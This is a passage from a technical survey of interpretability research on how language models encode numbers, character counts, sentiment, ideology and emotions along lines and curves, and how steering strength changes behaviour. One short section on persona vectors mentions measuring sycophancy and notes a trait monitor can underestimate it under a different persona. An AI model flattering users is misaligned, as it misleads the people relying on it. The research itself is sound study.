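In the logarithmic code, the step from 37 to 38 is about a tenth as long as the step from 3 to 4. The digit code's units circle is the same as the helix's T = 10 circle. But the position on the digit code's tens circle stays fixed from 30 to 39 and then jumps by 36° at 40, while the position on the helix's T = 100 circle moves by 3.6° each time the number increases by 1.

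On a circle with period T = 10, the cosine measures how close a number's last digit is to 0, going around the circle. It is −0.31 for 33, 37, 43 and 47, so a larger projection does not mean a larger number.

### Evidence for a line

*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) fitted ridge regressions to the activations of Llama 2 and Mistral models on addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits. Although the title refers to the value of numbers, the probes predicted log₂(x) instead of x, because regression on values up to ten billion was unstable. R² was high at every layer, and nonlinear probes did no better.

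But a high R² is easy to get here because the data contain equally many problems of each length. A probe that detected only how many digits a number has would already reach an R² of about 0.99, if numbers are spread evenly within each length. The probe on the first layer of Llama 2 7B did roughly this, predicting similar values for all numbers of the same length. Predictions at layer 10 were much closer to the true values, but the probes came within 1% of the number less than half the time at every layer.

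Zhu and colleagues also added a multiple of the probe's direction in layers 14 to 19 of Mistral 7B, and the model gave a larger answer 73% of the time. In one example, its answer to 2936 + 3519 went from 6,455 to 12,515. This shows that the direction affects the answer, but the test counts any larger number as a success, so it doesn't show how numbers are spaced along the direction.

Another of their experiments fits a digit-by-digit code better than a line. They asked Mistral for 5678 + 1234 and copied in activations from a run with 9999 in place of 5678. Copying only the activations at the "7" changed the answer from 6912 to 6932, as if the first number had been 5698. A probe at that position can read the value of the number so far, which is 567 in one run and 999 in the other, yet copying the activations changed only the tens digit.

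AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, measured how numbers are spaced along the first principal component, which was not fit to the numbers' values. They grouped numbers around successive powers of ten and estimated the factor by which the gap between neighboring groups grows. This factor is 10 on a linear scale and 1 on a logarithmic one. In six models it was between 0.54 and 1.33, so the spacing was roughly logarithmic or more compressed. The numbers were in nearly the right order in five of the models, but in Llama 3.1 8B the rank correlation was only 0.41.

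When AlQuabeh and colleagues used partial least squares to fit the direction to the numbers, the factor rose in every model, from 0.83 to 2.6 in Llama 2 7B and from 1.05 to about 15 in Mistral 7B. So fitting a direction can stretch a compressed scale, as it can for dates.

Length is a confound here too, because the number of digits grows with the logarithm of the value. As a control, AlQuabeh and colleagues used random letter strings with the same numbers of tokens. In Pythia 2.8B and Mistral 7B, these strings also lined up by length, with a rank correlation of 0.89 and similar compression. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) separates the two factors and finds that log value explains 55 to 63% of the variation in distances between number representations, compared with 8 to 15% for digit count. The compressed scale therefore seems to reflect size and not just length,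 though it leaves much of the variation unexplained.

### Evidence for digits and circles

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained a probe for each digit that maps an activation to a point in a plane and reads the digit from the point's angle. On held-out numbers below 2,000, the probes got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes for digits in other bases were usually less than 20% accurate, and a probe that used a single circle for the whole value was right less than 1% of the time. Llama 3 has one token for each number from 0 to 999, so its tokenizer does not force it to treat digits separately.

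The models' errors are also evidence against a noisy value code. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. When it compared two numbers that differed in one digit, its accuracy was 94% if that digit was the units, 97% if it was the tens and 92% if it was the hundreds. A noisy value code should make 121 and 122 much harder to tell apart than 121 and 721.

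Levy and Geva then edited single digits by reversing the sign of both coordinates on a digit's circle. This half turn adds 5 to the digit, modulo 10, so editing the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. On prompts such as "375 + 0 =", the model gave exactly the intended answer in 10 to 15% of cases and came close in about half. A similar edit along a line gave the exact answer less than 1% of the time. So the circles affect the answer, but the number is probably also represented elsewhere in the model.

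Periodic codes also appear in the way models compute sums. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, trained GPT-2 XL further on addition until it was right 99.7% of the time. They treated the scores it gives to the possible answers from 0 to 520 as a wave and split that wave into components with different periods. Then they removed either the long periods or the short ones (about 10 or less) from what the MLPs and attention layers contribute. Accuracy changed as follows:

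| Removed | From MLPs | From attention | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long periods | 35.9% | 99.1% | 5.9% |
| Short periods | 98.1% | 78.4% | 27.1% |

Removing the long-period components from the MLPs made the model's answers wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but left the last digit right. Removing the short-period components from attention made answers wrong by less than 6. The long-period components evidently supply the rough size of the answer, and the short-period components supply its last digit.

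Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed that models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a line with circles, and tested this in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They replaced the activation of one number in a sum with a simplified version and measured how much this raised the logit of the correct answer. In GPT-J, the real activation raised it by 8.34, the helix by 7.21, and a polynomial with as many terms as the helix by only 3.09. The circles without the line raised it by 6.83, so they alone produced most of the helix's effect on addition.

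Other tasks gave different results. When GPT-J divided by 5 and dropped the remainder, the polynomial and the helix both scored 4.55. When it multiplied by 1.5, the helix scored 5.16 and the polynomial 4.84, both lower than a fit that used the first nine principal components (6.65). These activations must contain some structure that the helix lacks.

### Rough size plus exact digits

A straight line fits GPT-J's representations of the numbers 0 to 99 with an R² of 0.997, but this fit is too imprecise for reliable addition. The numbers have a standard deviation of about 29, so this R² leaves a typical error of about 1.6 in each number read from the line. Adding two such readings gives a typical error of about 2.2, so the rounded sum would be correct only about 18% of the time. When Kantamneni and Tegmark added numbers along the fitted line, they got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right,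 while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right.

A circle can supply the precision that the line lacks. If the line puts a number between 34 and 41 and the units circle puts its last digit at 7, the number is 37. The line can be off by almost 5, and the angle on the circle by almost 18°, without causing a mistake. A larger error on the line makes the answer wrong by 10 but leaves the last digit correct. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low 46% of the time and 10 too high 28% of the time. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether these errors came from failing to carry a digit and found no evidence that they did.

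A comparison, by contrast, may need only the rough size. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two two-digit numbers. The activations lie on a curve, but the model relied largely on a single direction for each number. An attention head copies the first number to the position of the second, where the residual stream holds the sum

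v₁·f₁(y₁) + v₂·f₂(y₂)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, v₁ and v₂ are nearly orthogonal directions, and f₁ and f₂ are functions whose values need not be evenly spaced. Neurons in the next MLP compare the numbers within limited ranges, and neurons one layer later combine the results into a single answer. Moving the activation within the plane of v₁ and v₂ changed the model's choice predictably.

The numbers in each pair were at least 10 apart and had different first digits, so the task never required exact values. Choosing between 37 and 38 might depend on the circles. The interventions show that these directions are enough to change the answer, but Hindupur and colleagues do not claim that the model needs them. Even so, a curve in the activations doesn't mean that every computation uses it.

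### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) explains in detail how Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a curved code to decide where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. In the main example, lines hold at most 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". With its space, the word needs nine characters and only eight are left, so the model should start a new line. The input doesn't include the length of each token, so the model has to count characters itself.

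Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each number of characters since the last line break, from 1 to 150, and found that the averages formed a twisting curve. Six dimensions captured 95% of its variance. A linear probe also predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, so a probe's accuracy alone doesn't show that the counts lie on a line.

Training a relative of the sparse autoencoder also yielded ten features for the count. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count grows. Each feature's activation rises and then falls across its range, so the same size can occur at two counts. For example, a middling activation of the 35-to-55 feature could mean a count of 40 or 50, and the neighboring feature's activation shows which. Two features are active at most counts, and their relative sizes show where the count lies on the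 curve.

To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the six dimensions from an early layer. Predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. When they replaced the activations for the count in the "aluminum" example with the average activations for another count, the model's prediction of whether to break the line changed.

The model builds the count with attention, using the last line break as a reference token. One head attends to the line break for about the first four tokens and then spreads its attention over recent words, so its output depends on how many tokens have passed. It also corrects for unusually long or short words. The output of each important head in the first layer lies almost on a straight line, but the heads shift their attention away from the line break at different points, so their outputs add up to a curve.

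To notice the end of a line, the model has to compare the count i with the line width k. An attention head scores pairs of tokens with a dot product. If both quantities lay on a line, the dot product would be proportional to i·k, which grows with both numbers and has no peak where they are nearly equal. On a circle with period T, a head can rotate one of them by a fixed amount s, which gives the score

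cos(360°(k − i − s)/T)

After the rotation, the similarity between the character count and the line width is largest when exactly s characters remain, whatever the line width. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that perform this rotation on the actual curve. Before the rotation, the cosine similarity between matching counts and widths is at most about 0.25. Inside one such head, it is close to 1 for widths slightly above the count, so the head attends to the earlier line break when little room is left.

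A single head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model needs several heads with different offsets, which together produce a two-dimensional curve for the number of characters remaining. Near the end of the network, this number and the length of the next word lie in almost orthogonal directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. The boundary ranks a true line break above another position 91% of the time.

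The account also predicted a way to make the model err. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@" when it marks a position in lists of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" example drew attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the other 180 two-character strings had only a moderate effect.

### Why a curve separates neighboring values better

On a line, the only way to put more distance between neighboring counts is to make the line longer. Suppose no vector may be longer than 1, and compare three ways to place 150 counts:

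| Arrangement | Distance between neighboring counts |
|---|---|
| Straight line from −1 to 1 | 0.013 |
| One circle of radius 1 | 0.042 |
| Two circles of radius 0.71, with periods 150 and 30 | 0.151 |

The two-circle code uses four dimensions and separates neighbors 11 times as well as the line. A longer line would not help much, because normalization gives all vectors the same length. However long the line is, its points span less than 180° as seen from the origin, so 150 counts get an average of about 1.2° each. Giving each count its own dimension would separate them perfectly but take 150 dimensions.

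Bending the curve has the drawback of bringing some distant counts closer together. In the two-circle code, the cosine similarity between two counts is 0.99 when they are 1 apart, −0.10 when they are 15 apart and 0.65 when they are 30 apart. Gurnee and colleagues call this rebound in similarity *ringing* and found it in Haiku's activations. It also appeared in a simulation in which points on a six-dimensional sphere attract their near neighbors and repel all others, so it may be a general result of packing many ordered values into few dimensions.

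Haiku's character count is inexact even though it lies on a curve. After the first layers, probes trained to pick out the count have a typical error of 5 characters. The representation becomes more precise over the next layers as the curve bends more.

### Weekdays and months

In 2024, Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange weekdays and months in circles rather than along a line. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fitted such curves in Llama 3.1 8B for questions like "What is four days after Monday?" Distances along the curve roughly matched distances between the model's output probabilities.

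A projection onto a single direction cannot identify the day. If the seven days are spaced 51.4° apart on a circle, Tuesday and Thursday both have a projection of 0.62 on the direction that points to Wednesday. Rotating the circle by four steps takes Monday to Friday, but a model need not add four days that way. Hindupur and colleagues cite work by Feucht and colleagues in which Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

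Under Olah's definition of linearity, a day's distance from the center is its intensity, which for weekdays could mean confidence. If a model mixed the unit vectors of possible days in proportion to their probabilities, the result would have a length of 0.90 when Monday and Tuesday were equally likely, 0.22 when Monday and Thursday were equally likely, and zero when all seven days were equally likely. Gurnee and colleagues interpret Haiku's character count similarly, taking the nearest point on the curve as the estimate and the vector's length within the six dimensions as the confidence. They didn't test this interpretation, and they list how the model handles uncertainty in its count as an open question.

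Quantities that have an order but don't repeat in a cycle can also lie on curves. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) finds a curve for temperature. Moving activations along such curves, from one average activation to the next, changed the model's descriptions smoothly.

### Where the curves come from

One source of curvature may be the text itself. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, compare how often two words occur near each other with what their overall frequencies would predict. For names of months, the result depends mostly on how far apart the months are in the year, so January and March are related in about the same way as February and April. The dot products between word vectors approximately reproduce these relations.

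Points on a circle have this property, because the dot product of two of them depends only on the angle between them. Karkada and colleagues prove that the full solution is a sum of circles that go around once, twice, three times and so on per year. If the association between months falls off exponentially with the time between them, the circle that goes around n times has a radius proportional to

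1 / √(1 + π²σ²n²)

where σ is the distance over which the association fades, in units of half a year. With σ = 1, the second circle is about half as large as the first and the third about a third as large. The result is one main loop with smaller ripples. For sequences with two ends, such as years, the same argument gives a rippled curve with two ends.

This also explains why linear probes work so well on curves. A probe can add up waves of different frequencies to approximate a straight line, and each additional wave makes its estimate of the year more precise.

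When Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that contained two months, the months still formed a circle in word vectors of moderate size. They attribute this to the many other words that also vary with the season, because each month's associations with those words reveal its place in the year. The proofs cover word-vector models, but the predicted shapes also match the activations of the large language models they examined.

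The simple exponential version does not explain why periods of 2, 5 and 10 stand out for numbers, since its circles shrink steadily as the frequency rises. Those peaks would need another cause, such as an extra association between numbers that share a last digit. They seem to come from training on general text rather than on addition. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on addition alone, it developed no such peaks. It answered 94.4% of problems correctly, and its errors were often off by one. GPT-2 small, also trained only on addition, reached 54% accuracy, but it reached 100% when it started with number vectors from a model trained on ordinary text.

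## Graded concepts such as sentiment, ideology and emotion

Unlike years or sums, graded concepts such as praise, danger, ideology and fear have no exact values to look up, so the best available standard is usually a set of human ratings. Researchers often define an axis by its two ends, such as "safe" and "dangerous", and then check whether the items in between fall in the order people would put them in.

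### Semantic projection in word vectors

Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic projection*, tested this method on GloVe vectors, which are fixed word vectors with 300 entries each. To build an axis for size, they took the words "large", "big" and "huge" and the words "small", "little" and "tiny". They subtracted the vector of each word for small from that of each word for large, then averaged the nine results. The projection of "whale" onto this axis is its predicted size. Grand and colleagues built axes for 17 properties and applied them to nine categories, including animals, clothing, professions and cities. For each of 52 sensible pairings of category and property, such as animals and danger, 25 people rated every item on a slider from 0 to 100.

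The median correlation between the projections and the average ratings was 0.47, with a range from 0.94 for the gender of first names to −0.15 for the cost of cities. Disagreement among the raters accounts for part of the shortfall, because one person's ratings had a median correlation of 0.76 with the average of the others'. Correcting for this raises the median to 0.61. The projections put two items in the same order as the ratings 65% of the time, while people agreed with each other 73% of the time. Grand and colleagues report that the method reaches 90% of the possible maximum on this measure, but random guessing would order 50% of pairs correctly. The projections improve on guessing by 15 percentage points, about two thirds of the 23-point improvement that human agreement allows.

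The axis needs words for both ends. With only the words for the high end, the median correlation fell to 0.18, and with only those for the low end it was zero. The vector for "big" encodes much besides size, and subtracting "small" removes what the two words share. Suppose the first entry of each vector reflects how common a word is and the second reflects size, with "big" at (5, 1), "small" at (5, −1), "whale" at (1, 2) and "cat" at (3, −1). The dot product with "big" is 7 for the whale and 14 for the cat, which ranks the cat as larger. The difference between "big" and "small" is (0, 2), which gives 4 for the whale and −2 for the cat. But if "small" were a rarer word, at (1, −1), the difference would be (4, 2), and the cat would again rank as larger, with 10 to the whale's 8.

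The direction therefore depends on the words chosen for the two ends. The nine differences for one property point in quite different directions, each on average 57 degrees from the mean of the other eight. *Emo-H2A* (2026), which drives a robot's face from a language model's activations, found that emotional axes built from few words were unstable and that adding words improved them only up to about 50. With 50 words, the order of other words along the axes had an average rank correlation of 0.68 to 0.78 with human ratings, depending on the model.

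A few extreme items could produce a good correlation on their own. An axis might place whales and mice correctly because texts often call them huge and tiny, yet fail to order the animals in between. Grand and colleagues tested for this in the 31 combinations with significant results by removing the ten items with the most extreme ratings. The median correlation fell from 0.62 to 0.50, but agreement among the raters also fell, from 0.80 to 0.66. So the axes still capture some of the order among the less extreme items.

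### Ranking adjectives from mild to extreme

Some adjectives differ mainly in degree, such as "pretty", "beautiful" and "gorgeous". Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2020), in *BERT Knows Punta Cana is not just beautiful, it's gorgeous*, looked for a direction for degree itself, one that would work for beauty, age and temperature alike. They used BERT and put all the adjectives from a scale into the same ten sentences. They then subtracted the activation for the mildest adjective from the activation for the most extreme one and averaged the differences over many scales. New adjectives count as more intense the smaller their angle to this direction. The table shows the percentage of adjective pairs that each method ranked correctly in three collections, with the best version of the BERT and word2vec directions for each:

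| Method | DeMelo | Crowd | Wilkinson |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT direction | 65 | 74 | 93 |
| Same method with fixed word vectors (word2vec) | 63 | 66 | 80 |
| Rarer word is more intense | 58 | 61 | 75 |
| Word with fewer meanings is more intense | 49 | 66 | 72 |

Scores are lowest on DeMelo partly because 44% of its scales contain ties, which a continuous measure can hardly ever predict.

Word frequency is the main alternative explanation. In 75% of the scales, the mildest adjective is more common than the most extreme one. "Good" occurs 276 million times in Google's word counts, and "awesome" 10 million times. Subtracting the mild word's vector from the extreme word's therefore gives a direction that also runs from common words to rare ones. The BERT direction ranks the adjectives more accurately than frequency does, so it encodes more than frequency, but frequency could still explain part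 of a word's position on it. A cleaner test would use only scales on which the extreme word is at least as common as the mild one.

Word frequency can also be mistaken for positivity. *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (2022) examined a popular bias test that measures how close names lie to pleasant and unpleasant words. The regional differences in anti-Black bias that the test appeared to detect reflected how rare Black names were in each region's social media posts. Using the angle instead of the projection doesn't remove the problem, because cosine similarity underestimates how similar frequent words are, according to *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022).

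Extremity and positivity are easier to separate. Garí Soler and Apidianaki also built a direction from a single pair, "awesome" minus "good", and it ranked 65% of pairs correctly in DeMelo, where positive and negative adjectives are about equally common. A positivity direction would put "horrible" below "bad" and get most of the negative scales backwards, so this direction seems to capture extremity. Both kinds of direction would order positive words the same way, so a test needs negative words to distinguish them.

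### Correct order with incorrect spacing

All the scores for adjectives measure order. Suppose people rate three adjectives for beauty, and two axes give them these projections:

| | "pretty" | "beautiful" | "gorgeous" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Projection on axis A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Projection on axis B | 1 | 2 | 9 |

Both axes have a perfect rank correlation with the ratings, but only axis A has the right spacing. On axis B, "beautiful" is seven times as far from "gorgeous" as it is from "pretty", although people place it halfway between them. Ordinary correlation barely registers the error, since it is still 0.92 for axis B. The best straight-line conversion from axis B back to ratings gives 4.1, 4.7 and 9.2, which makes "beautiful" only slightly stronger than "pretty". (The human ratings may themselves be only ordinal.)

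An axis built from its two ends has no information about spacing. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, therefore fitted axes to graded ratings. For a word with vector w and rating y, they look for an axis f and constants c and b such that

w·f ≈ c·y + b

If people rate the danger of a dolphin at 2.1 and of a tiger at 4.9, the two projections should differ by 2.8c. Some versions also use the words for the two ends in the fit, for example as extra items with ratings outside the range of the real ones. Fitting improved the predictions markedly, especially where the axes built from end words did badly. Those axes had overestimated how large bees and ants are and how expensive tights and stockings are.

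When an axis is fitted to ratings, the fit imposes the spacing between the words, so only words left out of the fit can provide evidence about that spacing. With 300 numbers per vector and about 50 items in most categories, some axis will match almost any set of ratings exactly. Erk and Apidianaki tested on held-out words and measured the squared error in the predicted ratings as well as the order. For large sets of words, a fit to graded ratings is informative but far from exact. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) fitted axes in GloVe to ratings of 13,915 words and reached correlations of 0.73 for pleasantness, 0.67 for dominance and 0.58 for arousal (how agitating a word is). The pleasantness axis fits best, and it leaves almost half the variance in the ratings unexplained.

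### Political ideology

Political scientists grade American politicians with DW-NOMINATE scores, which are calculated from voting records rather than raters' judgments and run from −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, prompted three 7-billion-parameter models to write a statement by each of 552 politicians, nearly all members of the Congress that sat from 2019 to 2021. They recorded the output of every attention head just before the statement began and fitted a separate ridge regression for each head to predict the politician's score, giving 1,024 probes in Llama 2 7B.

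Probes on the best attention head in each model predicted the scores of held-out lawmakers with a rank correlation of about 0.85. Nonlinear probes did about equally well, while probes fitted to randomly shuffled scores reached about 0.15. Unlike the axes built from two ends, these probes were trained on graded labels, so they could in principle learn the spacing between scores.

Kim and colleagues also refitted the probes to the cubes of the DW-NOMINATE scores. Cubing keeps the politicians in the same order but moves the moderates closer together, turning 0.2 into 0.008 and 0.8 into 0.512. The rank correlation stayed near 0.84, but R² fell from about 0.8 to about 0.6. The drop suggests that politicians are spaced in the models' activations roughly as they are in DW-NOMINATE.

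However, a probe that detected only a politician's party could produce all these numbers. The same objection applies to latitude probes, with countries in place of parties. If the two parties are equally large and don't overlap on the scale, giving every Democrat one value and every Republican another yields a rank correlation of 0.87. If the party averages are also −0.4 and 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.15 within each party, party alone explains 88% of the variance in the scores and 50% of the variance in their cubes, a larger drop than the one in the experiment. Correlations within each party would be much better evidence of a graded scale.

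The probes captured something more general than party membership. Without refitting, they predicted the slant of 400 news outlets, as rated by politically balanced panels, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80. Within single essays, they scored arguments for immigration as liberal and arguments against it as conservative. When Kim and colleagues pushed the activations along the probes' directions, the essays shifted the intended way, though the correlation between the push and the rated slant was 0.61 in Llama 2 and below 0.4 in the other two models. These results are good evidence of a direction from left to right, but the correlations for news outlets could also arise if the outlets fell into left and right groups with little gradation in between.

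A model that only distinguished liberals from conservatives, with varying confidence, could produce a similar order if obscure senators, like obscure films, end up near the average. Comparing famous moderates with obscure hard-liners would test this.

An intermediate value can also result from a mix of opposing positions on separate concepts. Hu, Yang and colleagues warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single political axis can confuse separate concepts, and they use several dimensions instead. On one axis, a politician who is liberal on abortion and conservative on taxes may have the same projection as someone moderate on both.

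### Persona vectors

Researchers use the same approach to measure a chatbot's character. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, which are directions for traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each vector is the average activation over responses that show the trait minus the average over responses that don't. A larger projection onto the sycophancy vector might therefore mean stronger flattery, more of it or a clearer case of it.

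A trait's direction can depend on the role the model is playing. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* re-extracted trait vectors while the model played various personas and found that the same trait, such as assertiveness, had a different direction under each. These differences accompanied differences in how well the vectors worked as probes and in what they did when added to the activations. If a persona turned the direction for assertiveness by 60 degrees, the same amount of assertiveness would have half its former projection onto the old direction (cos 60° = 0.5), and a monitor calibrated on the default assistant would underestimate the trait.

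Giving a model a political perspective may cause a similar problem. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) builds 33 axes from pairs of opposite words while models adopt a liberal or a conservative perspective. The perspective changes how the models represent words in the second half of their layers, so a projection onto an axis built under one perspective is hard to compare with a projection from another, even within a single model.

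### Sentiment and emotion

Sentiment axes can work well without any labeled reviews. Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, wrote nine short stories, each meant to evoke a different emotion, and averaged Qwen3-4B's activations over 50 paraphrases of each story. They took the direction along which the nine averages varied most and pointed it toward joy. A random positive movie review had a larger projection along this axis than a random negative one 83% of the time, while a classifier trained on 5,000 labeled examples reached 84%. The presence, confidence and intensity readings all predict this result, and because the reviews were labeled only as positive or negative, it doesn't show whether "superb" has a larger projection than "good".

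Sofroniew and colleagues provide more evidence about degree in their study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. The vector for an emotion is the average activation over its stories minus the average across all emotions. They also removed the directions that explained half the variance on emotionally neutral text, because some activations responded to features unrelated to emotion. The stories were not labeled by strength of emotion, so the fitting cannot have imposed a graded scale.

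In the experiment with Tylenol, activation along "afraid" rose with the stated dose. A closer comparison used two prompts, in which a user reports feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams and asks for help getting more. In the early layers, activation along "terrified" doesn't differ clearly between the two prompts. The difference appears in later layers and is largest at the last token before the reply. The direction therefore doesn't simply respond to the larger digit, which was in the input from the start.

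This makes it less likely that the direction encodes the number itself. A prompt in which a larger number is safer, such as months of savings left, would test that further. To separate confidence from intensity, one could compare prompts that give a 1% and a 50% chance of the same injury, and then prompts that give the same chance of a mild and a fatal injury.

Sofroniew and colleagues also compared the size of activations with a graded quantity that played no part in constructing the vectors. They asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities and turned the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Helping to defraud elderly people scored 583, and being trusted with something important scored 2,465. Activation along "blissful" correlated with these scores at 0.71, and activation along "hostile" at −0.74. The activities came from eight categories, such as helpful,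 neutral and unsafe, so differences between categories may account for much of these correlations. Adding the "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303, so the directions influence the choices.

The activation along an emotion vector also depends on the layer and the position in the text where it is measured. In early layers, "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion produce similar activations at the emotion word, so these activations reflect the word more than its meaning in the sentence. The activation for the negated version falls to nearly zero only in later layers. In prompts where the user's emotion differed from the one expected in the reply, activations at the end of the user's message correlated at only 0.11 with those just before the reply. The activations reflect the emotion relevant to the current stretch of text,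 so averaging them over a conversation wouldn't measure a lasting mood.

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a direction that tracks a character's lasting emotional state. Their classifier chose among 15 emotions, and in scenes where a character hid an emotion, it was right 76% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing. But its activations on ordinary documents were very small, and even the passages with the largest activations contained little recognizable emotion. They concluded that the classifier may have learned quirks of its training data. The small activations helped reveal this possible problem, which couldn't be seen from the accuracy alone.

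The direction along which the 171 vectors vary most correlates with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.81, and the next one correlates with ratings of arousal at 0.66. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) repeated the analysis on two small open models and found correlations with pleasantness of up to 0.76 and 0.83. Arousal is less stable, and *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) notes that the strength of its axis depends on the stories used to find it.

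Axes fitted to graded scores show the same contrast. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B rate the pleasantness and arousal of 27 emotion words, then fitted axes to these ratings using vectors from labeled texts. Projections onto the axes correlated with the ratings at 0.97 for pleasantness and 0.87 for arousal, though 27 points are easy to fit. On 44,728 words that people had rated, the correlations were 0.71 for pleasantness and 0.23 for arousal. Sun and colleagues suggest that arousal depends on the situation, which a single word doesn't supply.

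Extremity also complicates the measurement of arousal. When Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations toward pleasantness, a separate classifier rated the resulting text 0.49 points higher in arousal on a scale from 1 to 5. Pushing them toward unpleasantness raised the rating by 0.22 points. People rate very pleasant and very unpleasant words as more arousing than neutral ones. An axis meant to measure how agitated a text is may therefore partly measure how far the text is from neutral.

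*AIPsy-Affect* (2026) provides stories for directly testing whether activations encode an emotion's intensity or only its presence, though it does not run the test. The stories convey an emotion without naming it, in a moderate and an extreme version. For rage, the extreme version might describe the discovery of a betrayal, while the moderate version describes irritation that builds up over a workday. Activations should be larger for the extreme version if they encode intensity, and about the same size for both if they only identify the emotion. The set also includes vivid but unemotional scenes, to check whether extreme scenes produce larger activations just because they are richer in detail.

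## What happens as steering strength rises

If the size of an activation along a direction encodes how strong an emotion is, gradually raising it should gradually strengthen the emotion in the model's output. Researchers can test this by steering, which replaces an activation x with x + αv, where v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. A plot of the model's behavior against α is called a *dose-response curve*. These curves are often smooth, but a smooth curve doesn't by itself show that the model stores the concept in degrees, because a feature that can only be on or off can produce the same curve when researchers average over many prompts.

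### Measuring a dose-response curve

Early work used steering mainly to control models. In 2023, Turner and colleagues computed a steering vector by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for a contrasting prompt. In 2024, Rimsky and colleagues averaged such differences over many pairs of prompts, and many later studies do the same.

A curve applies only to the layer and token positions where the researcher adds the vector. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tried every layer on a separate set of questions and chose layer 13 for Llama 2 7B and layer 21 for Qwen 1.5 14B. They added the vector only at the last token, while other researchers add it throughout the prompt or the reply.

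The unit of α also varies, because researchers do not always rescale v to length one. If v keeps its original length, α = 1 moves the activation by the full difference between the two groups' averages. *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) defines both versions and uses unit vectors in its tests. Strengths are still hard to compare between models. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of sycophancy, the effects of one family of vectors differed most from those of random vectors at α = 2,000 in a Gemma model, while α = 500 already degraded some of a Qwen model's output. Dividing α by the typical norm of the activations at the steered layer would make such figures easier to compare.

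The behavioral score can be a difference between logits or a count of replies that show the concept. Tan and colleagues used questions with two possible answers and subtracted one answer's logit from the other's. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, sampled 32 replies to each of 12 prompts at every strength and had another language model judge whether each reply showed the concept.

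A study also needs to check the quality of the output, because otherwise gibberish can count as a change in behavior. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) discards replies that have fewer than five tokens, repeat a token more than 15 times in a row, or are very improbable according to the unsteered model. It tests nine strengths from 0 to 20 and records the lowest one that changes the rate of a behavior by 10 percentage points, compared with the 3 to 4 points caused by rewording the prompts.

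A large push in any direction can change a model's behavior, so researchers compare v with other vectors of the same length. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) made this comparison for vectors meant to make a model perform a particular task. In a Llama model, the task vector had an effect of 0.82 on a normalized scale, and the four comparison vectors had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. In a Qwen model, the task vector had an effect of 0.54, but three of the comparison vectors had larger effects, between 0.61 and 0.67. Without the comparison, the Qwen result would have looked like evidence for a task direction.

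### From little effect to incoherence

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates a vector's effect on a concept from its effect on quality. For each prompt, the paper takes two matching answers, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review, and computes the model's probability of giving each. The log-odds of the positive answer over the negative one measure the model's *preference*. The sum of the two probabilities measures its *utility*, meaning its ability to give a sensible answer of either kind. Suppose steering lowers the probability of the positive answer from 6% to 0.9% and that of the negative answer from 2% to 0.1%. The odds of the positive answer rise from 3:1 to 9:1, but the combined probability of the two answers falls from 8% to 1%.

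In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, preference typically rose almost linearly at small steering strengths, then gradually flattened out. Utility stayed close to its maximum only in a narrow range of strengths around zero. Outside that range, it declined and then leveled off.

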